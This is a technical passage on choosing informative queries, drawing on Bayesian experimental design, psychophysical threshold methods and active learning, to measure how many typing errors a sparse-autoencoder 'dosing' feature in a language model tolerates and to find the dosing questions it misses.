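The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would remain if the auditor knew the curve. The answer to a good query is uncertain because the curve is uncertain, not because individual questions vary.

If the threshold is equally likely to be two, four or six errors and β is known to be 1, the feature's firing probabilities for a question with four errors are 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88 under the three thresholds, which average 0.5. The feature's response has an entropy of 1 bit, which would fall to 0.685 bits on average if the auditor knew the threshold, so the EIG is 0.315 bits. The first formula gives the same result. If the feature fires, the probabilities of the three thresholds become 8%, 33% and 59%, and their entropy falls from 1.585 bits to 1.270. If it doesn't fire, the probabilities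 are reversed and the drop is the same. A question with no errors has an EIG of only 0.04 bits, because the feature would almost certainly fire whichever threshold was right.

Loredo describes a shortcut for experiments in which the noise is the same for every input. The second term is then constant, so the best query is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. The shortcut can fail badly for yes/no answers. Suppose the auditor knows that the threshold is four errors but thinks the slope parameter is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. A question with four errors has the least predictable answer, but its EIG is zero because both slopes give a firing probability of 0.5. A question with six errors has a more predictable answer but an EIG of 0.11 bits.

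The full procedure for the dosing feature is short:

```
belief ← prior over (τ, β)
repeat until the query budget is spent:
    for each allowed number of errors s:
        p_mean ← average of p(s; τ, β) under belief
        EIG[s] ← H(p_mean) − average of H(p(s; τ, β)) under belief
    s* ← the s with the largest EIG
    y  ← 1 if the feature fires on a new question with s* errors, else 0
    belief ← belief × P(y given s*, τ, β), rescaled to sum to 1
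return belief
```

The Psi method in psychophysics runs this loop on human observers. θ can also represent a choice between rival explanations. If some queries take more resources than others, the auditor can subtract a penalty for this from the score, as Loredo notes. An auditor who cares only about the threshold can compute the EIG for τ alone, but should still update beliefs about β. Rainforth and colleagues warn that updating only some of the model's parameters discards information that would improve later choices.

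EIG also has a close link to D-optimality. When the response is linear in the parameters and everything is Gaussian, Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm (2026), in *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design*, give it as half the logarithm of a ratio of determinants:

EIG = ½ ln(det Cov(θ) ÷ det Cov(θ given y))

Maximising this means making the determinant of the final covariance matrix as small as possible, which is D-optimality with a prior.

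### Why EIG can be expensive to compute

In general, calculating EIG takes one average inside another. The outer average runs over parameter values and simulated answers. For each simulated answer, the formula needs p(y given s), which is itself an average over all the parameter values. The basic estimator draws N pairs of parameters and answers, and K further parameter values θ′ for each pair:

EIG(s) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ log [ p(yₙ given θₙ, s) ÷ ((1/K) Σⱼ p(yₙ given θ′ⱼ, s)) ]

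This takes N × K evaluations of the model for every candidate input, and the result is biased for any finite K. Rainforth and colleagues report that for most problems, the mean squared error falls no faster than the total computation to the power −2/3. Making this error ten times smaller takes about 32 times as much computation, compared with ten times for an ordinary average. In an adaptive experiment, the calculation also has to be repeated after every answer.

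A yes/no answer avoids most of this computation, because the auditor can calculate the score for both possible answers instead of simulating them. With 100 values of τ, 100 values of β and 21 possible numbers of errors, each round of the loop above evaluates a simple formula 210,000 times, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Computation becomes an obstacle when the answer is a continuous activation or a generated text and the model that predicts it has many parameters.

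Some methods reduce the computation needed by correcting the bias of the nested estimator, and others replace expected information gain (EIG) with a quantity that is faster to compute. Doumbouya and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on EIG from covariance and Fisher information matrices, without nested sampling. The bounds are exact in the linear Gaussian case and get looser as the response becomes more nonlinear, so they suit gentle curves better than sharp thresholds.

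### Choosing one query at a time

The loop above is *myopic*, because it picks the query that would be best if no others followed. This works well for estimating a feature's threshold, where nearly any informative query is useful immediately and leaves later options open. It can fail when a query is useful only in combination with another.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether amplifying the dosing feature makes the chatbot talk more or less about doses. An automated judge compares the answers and returns "A" or "B", but nobody recorded which letter means "more". Running the judge on the amplified answer has an EIG of zero, because the letter could mean either thing. Testing the judge on a pair of answers with a known result also has an EIG of zero, because it involves no amplified answer. If the judge is error-free, the two queries together settle the question, for a gain of 1 bit.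 If the auditor could also ask crowd workers with a 13% error rate, a myopic rule would select one worker first, for a gain of 0.44 bits, and then a second, for a total of 0.66 bits.

Planning also matters when one input affects the response to the next. *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* gives an example from neuroscience, in which the experimenter may have to show a series of priming stimuli to bring neurons into a particular state before presenting the test stimulus. A feature's activation on one text does not depend on separate texts processed before it, but earlier turns of a conversation can affect its activation on later turns.

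Planning every sequence of queries in advance quickly becomes impossible, since the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. One alternative is to train a policy, a program that maps the results so far to the next query, on many simulated experiments. Most of the computation then happens before the real experiment starts. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way on Twenty Questions in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, rewarding it for the expected information gain (EIG) of its questions. The training also improved the model's questioning in simulated medical consultations. Rewarding the information gained over several future questions could help further in settings that require planning. The paper tested a whole model's skill at asking questions, but a similar policy could in principle choose inputs for a feature.

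### Gains for recorded and simulated neurons

The best evidence of how much these methods speed up estimation comes from neuroscience. In 2009, Lewi, Butera and Paninski published a fast method for choosing each stimulus based on the information it would provide about a neuron. Their simulations suggested that it could make estimation about ten times faster. DiMattina and Zhang add that the remaining uncertainty in those simulations approached the theoretical minimum, and that the method still worked when parameters drifted during the experiment.

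In *Automating the design of informative sequences of sensory stimuli*, Lewi, Schneider and colleagues (2010) then tested the approach on recordings from 11 neurons in the auditory midbrain of zebra finches. The birds had heard 20 songs and 10 noise sounds, each about two seconds long and repeated ten times. They modelled each neuron's expected firing rate as the exponential of a weighted sum of the recent sound and the neuron's own recent spikes. The full model had 1,589 parameters, so the fit relied on a prior that favoured smooth weights.

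The experiment replayed existing recordings. At each step, the algorithm chose the most informative remaining 50-millisecond segment, looked up the neuron's actual response and updated the model. For comparison, the researchers fed the same segments to the model in random order. They measured how well each version predicted responses to a song and a noise sound that they had held back. On average, the random order needed about three times as many trials to reach the same accuracy. For individual neurons, the figure ranged from 1.6 to 6.3 times on the song and from 2 to 4.8 times on the noise. Lewi and colleagues expect larger gains in live experiments, where the algorithm could choose sounds that the birds had never heard. However, the replay didn't test whether the algorithm could do its calculations in time for a live experiment.

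Updating less often saves computation but can cancel the benefit. In another simulation, Lewi and colleagues periodically re-optimised the distribution from which they drew random sounds. Re-optimising every 200 time steps, or about half a second, still beat a fixed distribution, but doing so every 2,000 steps brought no major improvement. The optimised sounds also made the simulated neuron fire more, because in this model the information rises with the firing rate. With a logistic curve, however, inputs that almost always fire the feature are nearly useless for finding its threshold. An auditor who copies a stimulus-selection method from neuroscience therefore needs to check which response model the method assumes.

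Adaptive design has also helped with models that contain feedback. In *Adaptive Stimulus Design for Dynamic Recurrent Neural Network Models*, Doruk and Zhang (2019) simulated a network of one excitatory and one inhibitory unit with eight unknown parameters. Each stimulus was a three-second sum of five waves, chosen to maximise the Fisher information about one parameter, and the procedure took the eight parameters in turn. They chose this scheme because adding up the information about all eight would favour some parameters merely because of their units. The determinant of the Fisher information matrix avoids this problem, since a change of units only multiplies it by a constant, but it was harder to optimise.

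After 120 stimuli, the designed experiments had estimated seven of the eight parameters significantly more accurately than experiments with random stimuli, over 100 repetitions of each. Doruk and Zhang calculate that adaptive design saves about 32% of the stimuli, but they base this on how quickly the log-likelihood grew. This is a doubtful measure of accuracy because the two designs produced different data, and some data have a higher likelihood even when the estimates are no better. The spread of the estimates is more informative. If variance is inversely proportional to the number of stimuli, the standard deviations of the estimates imply that a random experiment would need 1.2 to 3.6 times as many stimuli to match a designed one, depending on the parameter. The ratio was 3.5 for the parameter with the largest relative error, the inhibitory unit's connection to itself, which affected the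 recorded unit only indirectly.

Finding the best stimulus was difficult because the search often got stuck at one that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. For one parameter, a search from a random starting point found the best wave amplitudes only 17.5% of the time, so reaching them with 99% probability would take about 23 searches. However, a stimulus doesn't have to be the best to be more useful than a random one.

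Adaptive design can also find the wide range of stimuli needed to tell apart parameters with similar effects, like the two weights of the hidden unit discussed earlier. DiMattina and Zhang describe a simulated neuron that receives inhibition from a neighbour with a wider field of view. Random stimuli also excited the neighbour, which kept the neuron in the lower part of its response range, where its output weight and baseline input were confounded. The designed stimuli drove the neuron over its full range, making it possible to recover the true values.

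In both of these simulations, the assumed model generated the data. An auditor of a network feature can't be sure that the assumed model is correct, and a two-point design can't show that the curve isn't logistic, because some logistic curve passes through any two firing rates.

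## Finding how much change in the input a feature tolerates

The logistic curve runs from a firing rate of 100% on intact questions to 0% on hopelessly garbled ones, and a real feature may reach neither. The dosing feature may stay off for some perfectly spelled dosing questions. It may also fire on a few messages in which nobody could still find a question about a drug. Psychophysicists have the same trouble with human observers, who sometimes press the wrong button and sometimes guess right. They use a curve with two more parameters, the *psychometric function*. Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018), in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, give its general form. For a feature that stops firing as typing errors accumulate, it becomes:

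p(s) = g + (1 − g − λ) ÷ (1 + exp(β(s − τ)))

| Parameter | For a human observer | For the dosing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, τ | Stimulus strength halfway up the curve | Number of errors halfway down the curve |
| Slope, β | How quickly detection improves with strength | How quickly firing drops off as errors increase |
| Guess rate, g | Rate of correct or "yes" answers to undetectable stimuli | Firing rate on messages garbled beyond recognition |
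| Lapse rate, λ | Rate of wrong answers to obvious stimuli | Share of error-free dosing questions that leave the feature off |

Unlike people, who lapse at random, a feature lapses on particular messages, so the auditor can read them and look for something they share, such as brand names in place of generic ones. Features may also have higher lapse rates than people. In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated human observers with lapse rates between 0.5% and 3.5%. The SAE features that Tian and colleagues tested missed 6% to 15% of suitable texts on average.

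This matters because many threshold methods assume a fixed lapse rate. Chopin and colleagues cite Wichmann and Hill, who found no bias when the true rate was within one percentage point of the assumed one. Measuring a lapse rate of 10% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 error-free dosing questions, so it is often easier to leave λ as an unknown in the model. The auditor should also say which threshold they report. With a lapse rate of 10% and a guess rate of zero, the feature fires on 45% of questions at τ, the midpoint of the curve, so it reaches the 50% level at a different number of errors.

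### The threshold depends on the cutoff

Lowering the cutoff for firing makes a feature fire on more messages of every kind, which raises the number of errors it seems to tolerate. People differ in a similar way. Someone who says "yes" at the slightest suspicion appears to hear fainter tones than someone more cautious. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, correct for this by comparing two rates of "yes" answers:

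d′(s) = z(p(s)) − z(p₀)

Here p₀ is the false alarm rate, the rate of "yes" answers when there is no stimulus, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(1%) = −2.33. For the dosing feature, p₀ is the firing rate on messages that don't concern dosing. If p₀ is 1% and the feature fires on half of the dosing questions with four errors, d′ at four errors is 2.33. If the company then lowers the cutoff until p₀ reaches 5%, and the feature's scores follow normal curves with the same spread in both groups, d′ stays the same and the feature fires on 75% of those questions. The threshold has gone up, but the feature separates dosing questions from other messages no better than before, so a threshold means little unless p₀ is reported with it.

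The same problem affects thresholds measured for whole models. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed images of filtered noise to eight open models with two to eight billion parameters and asked each model, using 25 different wordings, whether it could see a pattern. For each wording and each level of detail in the noise, they fitted a curve to the "yes" answers at 160 contrasts and took the contrast at which the curve reached 50% as the threshold. The estimates depended heavily on the wording. But the fitted curve had no guess rate, so it always started from 0% "yes" at zero contrast. A wording that made a model readier to answer "yes" would therefore have lowered the estimated threshold even if the model saw no better, which may account for some of the differences between wordings.

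### Staircases, QUEST and Psi

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested a fixed set of levels, an approach called the *method of constant stimuli*. With ten images at each contrast, they used 1,600 images per curve. Adaptive methods can often find a threshold in about a hundred trials or fewer.

The simplest method is the *up-down staircase*. The auditor starts with, say, a dosing question that contains eight errors. If the feature fires, the next question has one more error, and if it stays off, the next has one fewer. The number of errors drifts towards the level at which the feature fires half the time, because the steps up and down balance there. If the auditor instead adds *a* errors each time the feature fires and removes *r* each time it stays off, the steps balance at the firing rate *p* for which *p* × *a* = (1 − *p*) × *r*. For example, adding one error and removing three leads to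 a firing rate of 75%.

Small steps take a long time to reach the threshold and large ones keep overshooting it, so later methods shrink the steps as they go. PEST (Parameter Estimation by Sequential Testing) halves the step whenever the direction reverses. *Stochastic approximation* divides the initial step by the number of trials so far, and its accelerated version shrinks the step only when the answer changes. If the change in the input is measured in typing errors, the step can't be smaller than one error.

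A staircase sets the next level from the last few answers, whereas QUEST (Watson and Pelli, 1983) uses all of them. *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method* (King-Smith et al., 1994) divides QUEST into three parts: a prior for the threshold, a rule for choosing the next stimulus and a rule for the final estimate. After each answer, the method updates the probabilities of the candidate thresholds by Bayes' rule and runs the next test at the current threshold estimate. King-Smith's variant, ZEST, uses the mean of the distribution as that estimate.

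QUEST and ZEST save trials by assuming a slope. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* explains that estimating the slope too takes many more trials, but that assuming the wrong slope can bias the threshold estimate. Vision researchers can take a typical slope from earlier participants, but an auditor usually has no such record for features, so assuming a slope is riskier.

Kontsevich and Tyler's 1999 Psi method estimates threshold and slope together. It runs the loop from the previous section, choosing the stimulus with the highest expected information gain (EIG) about both parameters. Lesmes and colleagues report that when observers must pick one of two alternatives, Psi concentrates its trials near the threshold and at two other levels, where people are right about 70% and 90% of the time. For comparison, *A reliable and efficient adaptive Bayesian method*, a paper on people's sense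 of where their legs are, cites Kingdom and Prins's estimate that the method of constant stimuli may take as many as 400 trials to measure threshold and spread accurately.

Psi spends trials on the slope even if the experimenter only cares about the threshold. Prins's *psi-marginal* method (2013) instead uses the EIG for the threshold alone, which it gets by summing over the other parameters before it calculates the entropy:

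P(τ) = Σ over β, g and λ of P(τ, β, g, λ)

Information about the slope then counts only if it also helps to locate the threshold. According to the Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method*, the user can treat each of the four parameters as a target, a nuisance or fixed. For the dosing feature, τ would be the target and the other three nuisances. QUEST+, which Watson published in 2017, extends the entropy rule to stimuli that vary in several ways and to more than two possible answers. An auditor could use it to distinguish between no firing, weak firing and strong firing.

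### How much the better methods save

A good step rule can do as well as Psi when only the threshold is needed. Rinderknecht and colleagues tested six methods on 240 simulated observers, running each method 1,000 times per observer with 60 trials per run. On a scale where 1 means a perfect threshold estimate for every observer, PEST, accelerated stochastic approximation and Psi all scored about 0.88, and constant stimuli scored 0.72. Psi had the best score for the slope, 0.85, although all six methods tended to overestimate the slope. However, none of the simulated observers lapsed, and a few lapses early in a run can send a staircase far in the wrong direction.

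Chopin and colleagues included lapses in their simulations of 60 to 120 trials and compared constant stimuli with five Bayesian methods (ZEST, Psi, psi-marginal and two versions that adjust the range of candidate stimuli during the run). For observers whose performance rose steadily with stimulus strength, the Bayesian methods had median biases below 1%, compared with more than 3.5% for constant stimuli. Psi-marginal and its adjustable-range version did best. Compared with constant stimuli, psi-marginal had 11 times less bias with 60 trials, and its estimates varied 3.6 times less with 120. Psi-marginal needed about 60 trials to match Psi's performance with 120.

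Part of the gain over constant stimuli comes from how Chopin and colleagues placed the levels. They spread nine levels over a 3,000-fold range, so only a few trials could fall near any one threshold, and they note that experimenters would normally concentrate the levels more. The dosing audit has a narrower range, from 0 to 15 errors. If β = 1 and τ = 4, testing evenly across that range takes about four times as many queries as testing at the threshold.

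A feature should also need fewer queries than these observers, who chose between two alternatives and so would be right half the time by guessing. At the midpoint of the curve, a 50% guess rate reduces the Fisher information in each answer to a third of what it would be with no guessing. Lesmes and colleagues found that 25 or fewer trials were enough to estimate human yes/no thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.15 log units, or roughly 26% to 41%.

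### When firing rises before it falls

All of these methods can estimate the threshold very badly if they assume the wrong shape for the curve. Chopin and colleagues also simulated observers who do better as the stimulus gets stronger, up to a point, and then get worse. This happens in depth perception, where people can fail to fuse the two eyes' images if they differ too much. When the methods assumed a steadily rising curve, all of them, including constant stimuli, had median biases above 4,000%, because the observer fails on some strong stimuli and a steadily rising curve can only account for those failures with a very high threshold.

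Such a large percentage is possible because the true thresholds could be far smaller than the highest estimate allowed. If an observer's threshold were 20 arcseconds and the estimate were the maximum of 1,300, the error would be 6,400%. On a scale of 0 to 15 typing errors, estimating a threshold of 4 as 15 would be an error of only 275%, but the result would still be useless.

Letting the fitted curve fall after rising reduced the median bias to below 5% for every method. With psi-marginal and 120 trials, this flexibility had no drawback when the true curve rose steadily. With 60 trials, psi-marginal wrongly reported a measurable threshold for about 4% of observers who answered at random, up from almost none. Psi did so for more than a fifth of them. These results are a best case because Chopin and colleagues fitted the same family of curves that had generated the answers, whereas an auditor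 doesn't know what family a feature's curve belongs to.

There are reasons to expect some features to behave this way. Suppose a narrower feature for ibuprofen has absorbed some of the cases that the dosing feature would otherwise respond to, so the dosing feature stays off when "ibuprofen" is spelled correctly. One typing error could switch the narrower feature off and the dosing feature on, and further errors could switch the dosing feature off again. In a TopK SAE, a feature can also come back on because errors have weakened the features it competes with. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that some whole models were most sensitive to patterns of medium detail and less sensitive to finer and coarser ones. An auditor who varied the level of detail would find two thresholds for such a model.

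To check for this, the auditor can take 20 dosing questions and run each with every number of errors from 0 to 15, adding one error at a time to the same text. That takes 320 forward passes. If the feature stops firing on a question and later fires again as errors are added, its response to that question is not monotonic. If the share of questions on which it fires also rises noticeably at some point, the auditor needs a curve that can rise and fall.

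### Breaking points in the dosing audit

Adding errors cumulatively also gives each question a *breaking point*, the smallest number of errors at which the feature stays off. Suppose the feature fires on the original question and, once off, stays off as errors accumulate. The breaking point then has 16 possible values: 1 to 15, or more than 15. Since each query can halve the possibilities, *bisection* finds the breaking point in four queries. For example, if the feature is off at eight errors, on at four, on at six and off at seven, the breaking point is seven.

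The response curve p(s) gives the share of questions whose breaking points exceed s, because the feature fires on a question with s errors exactly when that question's breaking point is above s. The threshold is the median breaking point, and the slope shows how much breaking points vary across questions. If the curve is shallow, the feature stops firing on some questions after one or two errors and on others only after many.

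Bisection is an inefficient way to find the median, τ. Suppose the breaking points follow a logistic distribution with scale 1 (β = 1), and let F be the share of them below a given question's breaking point. The derivative of the log-density with respect to τ is 2F − 1. Since F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this derivative has a variance of 1/3, which is the Fisher information in one exact breaking point. Bisection takes four queries, so this is 1/12 per query. One yes/no answer from a new question tested at τ gives 1/4, three times as much, because bisection uses most of its queries to locate one question's breaking point more precisely, which adds little information about the others.

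Bisection gives more in return, however. The table compares three ways to use 120 queries, with errors treated as continuous for the first two.

| Queries | Standard error of τ | Standard error of β |
|---|---|---|
| 120 new questions at the threshold | 0.18 | No estimate |
| 60 new questions at each of the two D-optimal levels | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Bisection of 30 questions | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Bisection estimates the slope as precisely as the D-optimal design, without an initial guess at τ and β. It also doesn't depend on the logistic assumption, because the auditor can plot the 30 breaking points directly. If half the questions break at about two errors and half at about ten, the plot shows two clusters, and the auditor may learn why by reading the questions. A threshold method would give a single number between two and ten, at which hardly any question breaks.

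Bisection may give a misleading answer if the feature can turn back on. For example, a feature might fire on a question with up to two errors, turn off at three and four, fire again from five to nine, and then stay off. Bisection tests the question at 8, 12, 10 and 9 errors and returns a breaking point of 10, so it misses the gap at three and four.

These savings may not justify the extra work when a program can add the errors and running the model takes little compute. Running 200 questions at each of the 16 error counts takes 3,200 forward passes and finds every breaking point and gap. Adaptive methods are more useful when each query takes a person's time. The company also needs to know how many errors human readers tolerate, since a feature that turns off at four errors matters much less if nobody can understand a question with that many. Bisection is a poor way to measure this, because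 a reader who has seen a question with four errors will recognise it with eight. Psi-marginal with a new question each time avoids this problem.

### Changing several things at once

Real messages differ in more than their number of errors. The auditor may also want to vary the length of the message, the share of errors in the drug's name and how unusual the wording is. The threshold then becomes a boundary in several dimensions, which four parameters are unlikely to describe.

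A *Gaussian process* is a surrogate model that doesn't assume a particular curve. For each input x, it predicts a score with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), assuming that similar inputs have similar scores. The standard deviation is small near inputs the auditor has tested and increases with distance from them. A fixed S-shaped function converts the score into a firing probability. The boundary is where the score equals c, the value that gives a firing probability of 50%. The same model works in one dimension for curves that rise and fall.

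Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, compared acquisition rules for finding such boundaries from yes/no answers. The *straddle* rule favours inputs that are uncertain and close to the estimated boundary:

straddle(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − c|

*Look-ahead* rules instead calculate how each possible answer would change the model. A local look-ahead rule counts only the improvement at x itself. A global one adds up the improvement over a set of reference inputs spread across the whole space. Let π(r) be the probability, under the current model, that reference input r lies inside the firing region, and let H be entropy. One of their global rules picks the x with the largest value of:

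gain(x) = Σᵣ H(π(r)) − E_y Σᵣ H(π(r) after answer y at x)

A Gaussian process has no exact formula for its updated scores when the answers are yes/no. Letham and colleagues used a normal approximation to the current scores and found exact formulas for the updated π(r), so choosing the next input generally took less than a second.

In a two-dimensional test, all the rules beat a *quasi-random* design, which spreads inputs evenly without using the answers. The straddle rule and one of the local rules were among the best. That local rule did worse than the quasi-random design in tests with six and eight dimensions, and the straddle rule did worse in eight. The most reliable global rules did best. The same pattern appeared in simulated answers based on a real visual task with eight varying image properties.

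The local rules failed because they kept testing extreme inputs. In the six-dimensional test, one of them placed 99% of its queries near an edge of the space, compared with 47% for the quasi-random design. The model's uncertainty is high at the edges, so a query there gives a lot of information about that spot but little about the interior. For the dosing feature, this would mean testing mostly the longest and shortest messages, with either no errors or 15. An auditor who varies only two properties can safely use the straddle rule. With six or more, a global rule is better, and a quasi-random design is worth running alongside it to check that the adaptive one helps.

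Letham and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to noise in the yes/no answers. An auditor using a JumpReLU SAE can partly avoid this noise by reading an inactive feature's score, which shows how far the feature is below its threshold. Suppose the scores are normally distributed across messages, with the same standard deviation at every number of errors. When the average score at a given number of errors is at the threshold, a yes/no answer provides 64% of the information about that average that the score does. When the average is two standard deviations from the threshold, this falls to 13%. Scores are therefore most useful early on, when the auditor doesn't yet know where the boundary is.

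### Policies trained on simulated experiments

An auditor can also let a policy trained in advance choose the queries, as discussed in the previous section. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains one network both to choose queries and to estimate the unknown parameters. After each simulated answer, the network's reward is the increase in the log-probability that its estimate gives to the true values. The expected total reward over an experiment is a lower bound on the total information gained, so the training favours sequences of queries that are informative together. The user can also tell the trained network which parameters matter, much as in psi-marginal.

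ALINE seems to bring little benefit when estimating a single threshold. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares ALINE, QUEST+, psi-marginal and the paper's own learned policy, IMBUE, in simulated yes/no experiments of 30 trials with unknown threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate. All four had comparable errors when they started with no earlier data. ALINE chooses queries faster than Psi, but Psi is already fast enough for the dosing feature.

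IMBUE can improve its estimates with data from earlier participants. When Zhao and colleagues gave it data from five similar participants, it had lower errors than the other methods from the second trial onwards, though the gap narrowed towards the end. Data from unrelated participants did little harm, partly because a filter discards data that conflict with the current participant's answers so far. An auditor who measures how well hundreds of features in one SAE tolerate typing errors could treat the features already measured as the earlier participants. But Zhao and colleagues warn that the filter is less reliable in the first few trials, when earlier data help most.

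## Choosing inputs from a pool of texts or images

Most differences between stored messages don't fall on a scale, unlike the number of typing errors, which the auditor can increase one at a time. For example, one question gives a toddler's weight, another quotes a pharmacy label, and another never names the drug. To find the dosing questions that the feature misses, the auditor has to choose from the 99,000 silent messages as they are, using a surrogate model that predicts each message's label from its text.

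The surrogate usually starts from an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes for each text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A small classifier, trained on the labels so far, uses the embedding of message x to compute p(x), the probability that x concerns dosing. Retraining the classifier takes seconds, so the auditor can rescore the whole pool after every label.

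### Uncertainty, disagreement and information

The simplest acquisition rule is *uncertainty sampling*, which Lewis and Gale introduced in 1994. It picks the message with the highest entropy:

H(p(x)) = −p(x) log₂ p(x) − (1 − p(x)) log₂(1 − p(x))

For a yes/no label, this is the message with p(x) closest to 0.5.

*Query by committee* uses C surrogates instead of one. The auditor might train each on a different random resample of the labelled messages, so that they mostly agree on similar messages but can differ on the rest. Each surrogate votes "yes" or "no" on each message, and the rule picks the message with the most evenly split vote. If V(x) surrogates vote "yes" on message x, its score is the *vote entropy*, H(V(x) ÷ C).

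*Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement* (BALD), which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed, scores a message by its expected information gain (EIG) about the surrogate's parameters θ:

BALD(x) = H(average of p_θ(x)) − average of H(p_θ(x))

This is the prediction-based form of the EIG from earlier, averaged over the parameter values that are plausible given the labels so far. A committee can stand in for those values. Measuring the entropy of the parameters directly would require refitting the surrogate for every candidate and every possible label, which is about 200,000 refits per query in the dosing audit.

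The table applies the three scores, in bits, to invented predictions from a committee of four.

| Message | Members' probabilities of "dosing" | Entropy of the average | Vote entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "can i just take half" | 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "how mcuh ibuprofin for 4 yr old" | 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| "what time do you open" | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

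Uncertainty sampling picks "can i just take half", which could be about a tablet or a sandwich, and human readers can't tell which. About half of the labels for messages like this would be "yes", so the predictions would stay near 0.5 however many the auditor labelled. If the pool contains 200 such messages, labelling them could use up the entire budget.

The ibuprofen message is almost as uncertain, but for a different reason. Two committee members recognise misspelled drug names and two don't, and a label would show which pair is right. BALD clearly separates the two messages, but vote entropy doesn't, because tiny differences between the members' predictions around 0.5 are enough to split the vote on the ambiguous message.

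Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which entropy-based rules kept selecting inputs from noisy regions and near the decision boundary. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this behaviour "noise-seeking" and describes it as common in active learning.

### How many labels a good choice can save

The standard example is a threshold on a line. Suppose every message above a certain activation concerns dosing and no message below it does. The auditor can sort the messages by activation and find the threshold by bisection. To reduce the share of misclassified messages to ε, bisection takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels and random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021, *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*). In a large pool, an average error of 1% takes about five labels by bisection and 50 by random sampling,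 and an average error of 0.1% takes about eight and 500.

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) shows that this saving depends heavily on the kind of rule to be learned. If the dosing questions fill a short interval somewhere on the line instead of everything above a cut, each "no" rules out very little. In the worst case, the auditor has to label nearly every point to find the interval, and the number of labels returns to the order of 1/ε.

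A linear classifier in two or more dimensions has the same problem when the inputs must come from a pool. The points in the pool might lie along a convex curve, where a straight line can separate any single point from all the others, so labeling one point gives almost no information about the rest. In two dimensions, an auditor who can write new inputs can regain the exponential reduction in labels by testing points outside the pool. This doesn't help for intervals. Writing new inputs also isn't always practical. A feature has an activation on any string of text, but invented text can be too unnatural for a person to label sensibly.

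These are worst cases, and some pools are easier. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy note that the saving remains for linear classifiers through the origin when the data are spread evenly over a sphere. The dosing pool is probably closer to the worst case, since the missed questions are a tiny group in an unknown part of the pool.

Noise and a badly chosen model can also remove the saving. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy summarise what Kääriäinen showed in 2006:

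- If every label is wrong with a probability clearly below 50%, and the surrogate can represent the best possible rule, the exponential saving survives.
- If some labels are close to coin tosses, the number needed can rise to the order of 1/ε², as with random sampling.
- If the surrogate can't represent the true rule, the number can rise to the order of 1/ε² even when every label is correct.

It takes about 270 readers to determine with 95% confidence whether 55% or 45% of readers would call "can i just take half" a dosing question. Labelling other kinds of message doesn't help.

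Crowd workers' 13% error rate would therefore not reduce the saving if it were the same for every message. The surrogate is the bigger worry, because a small text classifier won't exactly match human judgement about what counts as a dosing question.

Some gain remains even then. Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proves that the leading term in the number of labels is always smaller for active learning than for random sampling, and that the ratio of the active term to the random one is proportional to the error rate of the best rule in the class. For a given surrogate and labelling task, this ratio stays constant as ε shrinks. The reduction is much larger for a surrogate that can reach 2% error than for one that can't get below 20%. But the leading term describes the number of labels needed when ε is very small, and an audit with 200 labels may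 never reach such a small ε.

An auditor can avoid the coin tosses by allowing the surrogate to label messages "unclear". Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy count each such label as 0.49 of an error, slightly less than the 0.5 that a random guess averages. Learning a threshold then takes on the order of log²(1/ε) labels for any distribution of the data. The auditor should still report how many messages were left as unclear, because the estimate of recall depends on how the auditor counts them.

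### The cold start for rare features

All of these rules need a surrogate that already has some predictive ability. The dosing feature fires on 1% of the pool, so a random sample of 200 messages contains about two that fire it, and 13% of such samples contain none. The auditor can look up the activations for stored messages, but the problem remains when queries are limited, as with labels for silent messages. As in the opening example, if missed dosing questions make up 0.5% of the silent messages, 200 random labels would find only about one. A committee trained on one "yes" and 199 "no" labels predicts "no" almost everywhere, so its members agree and BALD has little basis for choosing the next message.

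No acquisition rule can entirely avoid these extra queries. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies linear classifiers with imperfect labels and normally distributed inputs. Even if the learner can write its own inputs, it needs on the order of min(1/p, 1/ε) extra queries, where p is the share of the rarer class and ε is the error tolerance. At p = 0.5%, 1/p is 200, the auditor's whole budget. To avoid these queries, the auditor needs information from a source other than the labels.

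One option is to divide the pool by the feature's activation into silent, weakly firing and strongly firing messages, and label some from each group. This quickly finds many dosing questions, but the feature will fire on nearly all of them. The sample also greatly overrepresents firing messages, so a surrogate trained on it will overestimate how common dosing questions are. With a JumpReLU SAE, the auditor can also divide the silent messages by how far their scores fall below the threshold. This helps to find dosing questions that the feature narrowly misses, but not those to which it doesn't respond at all.

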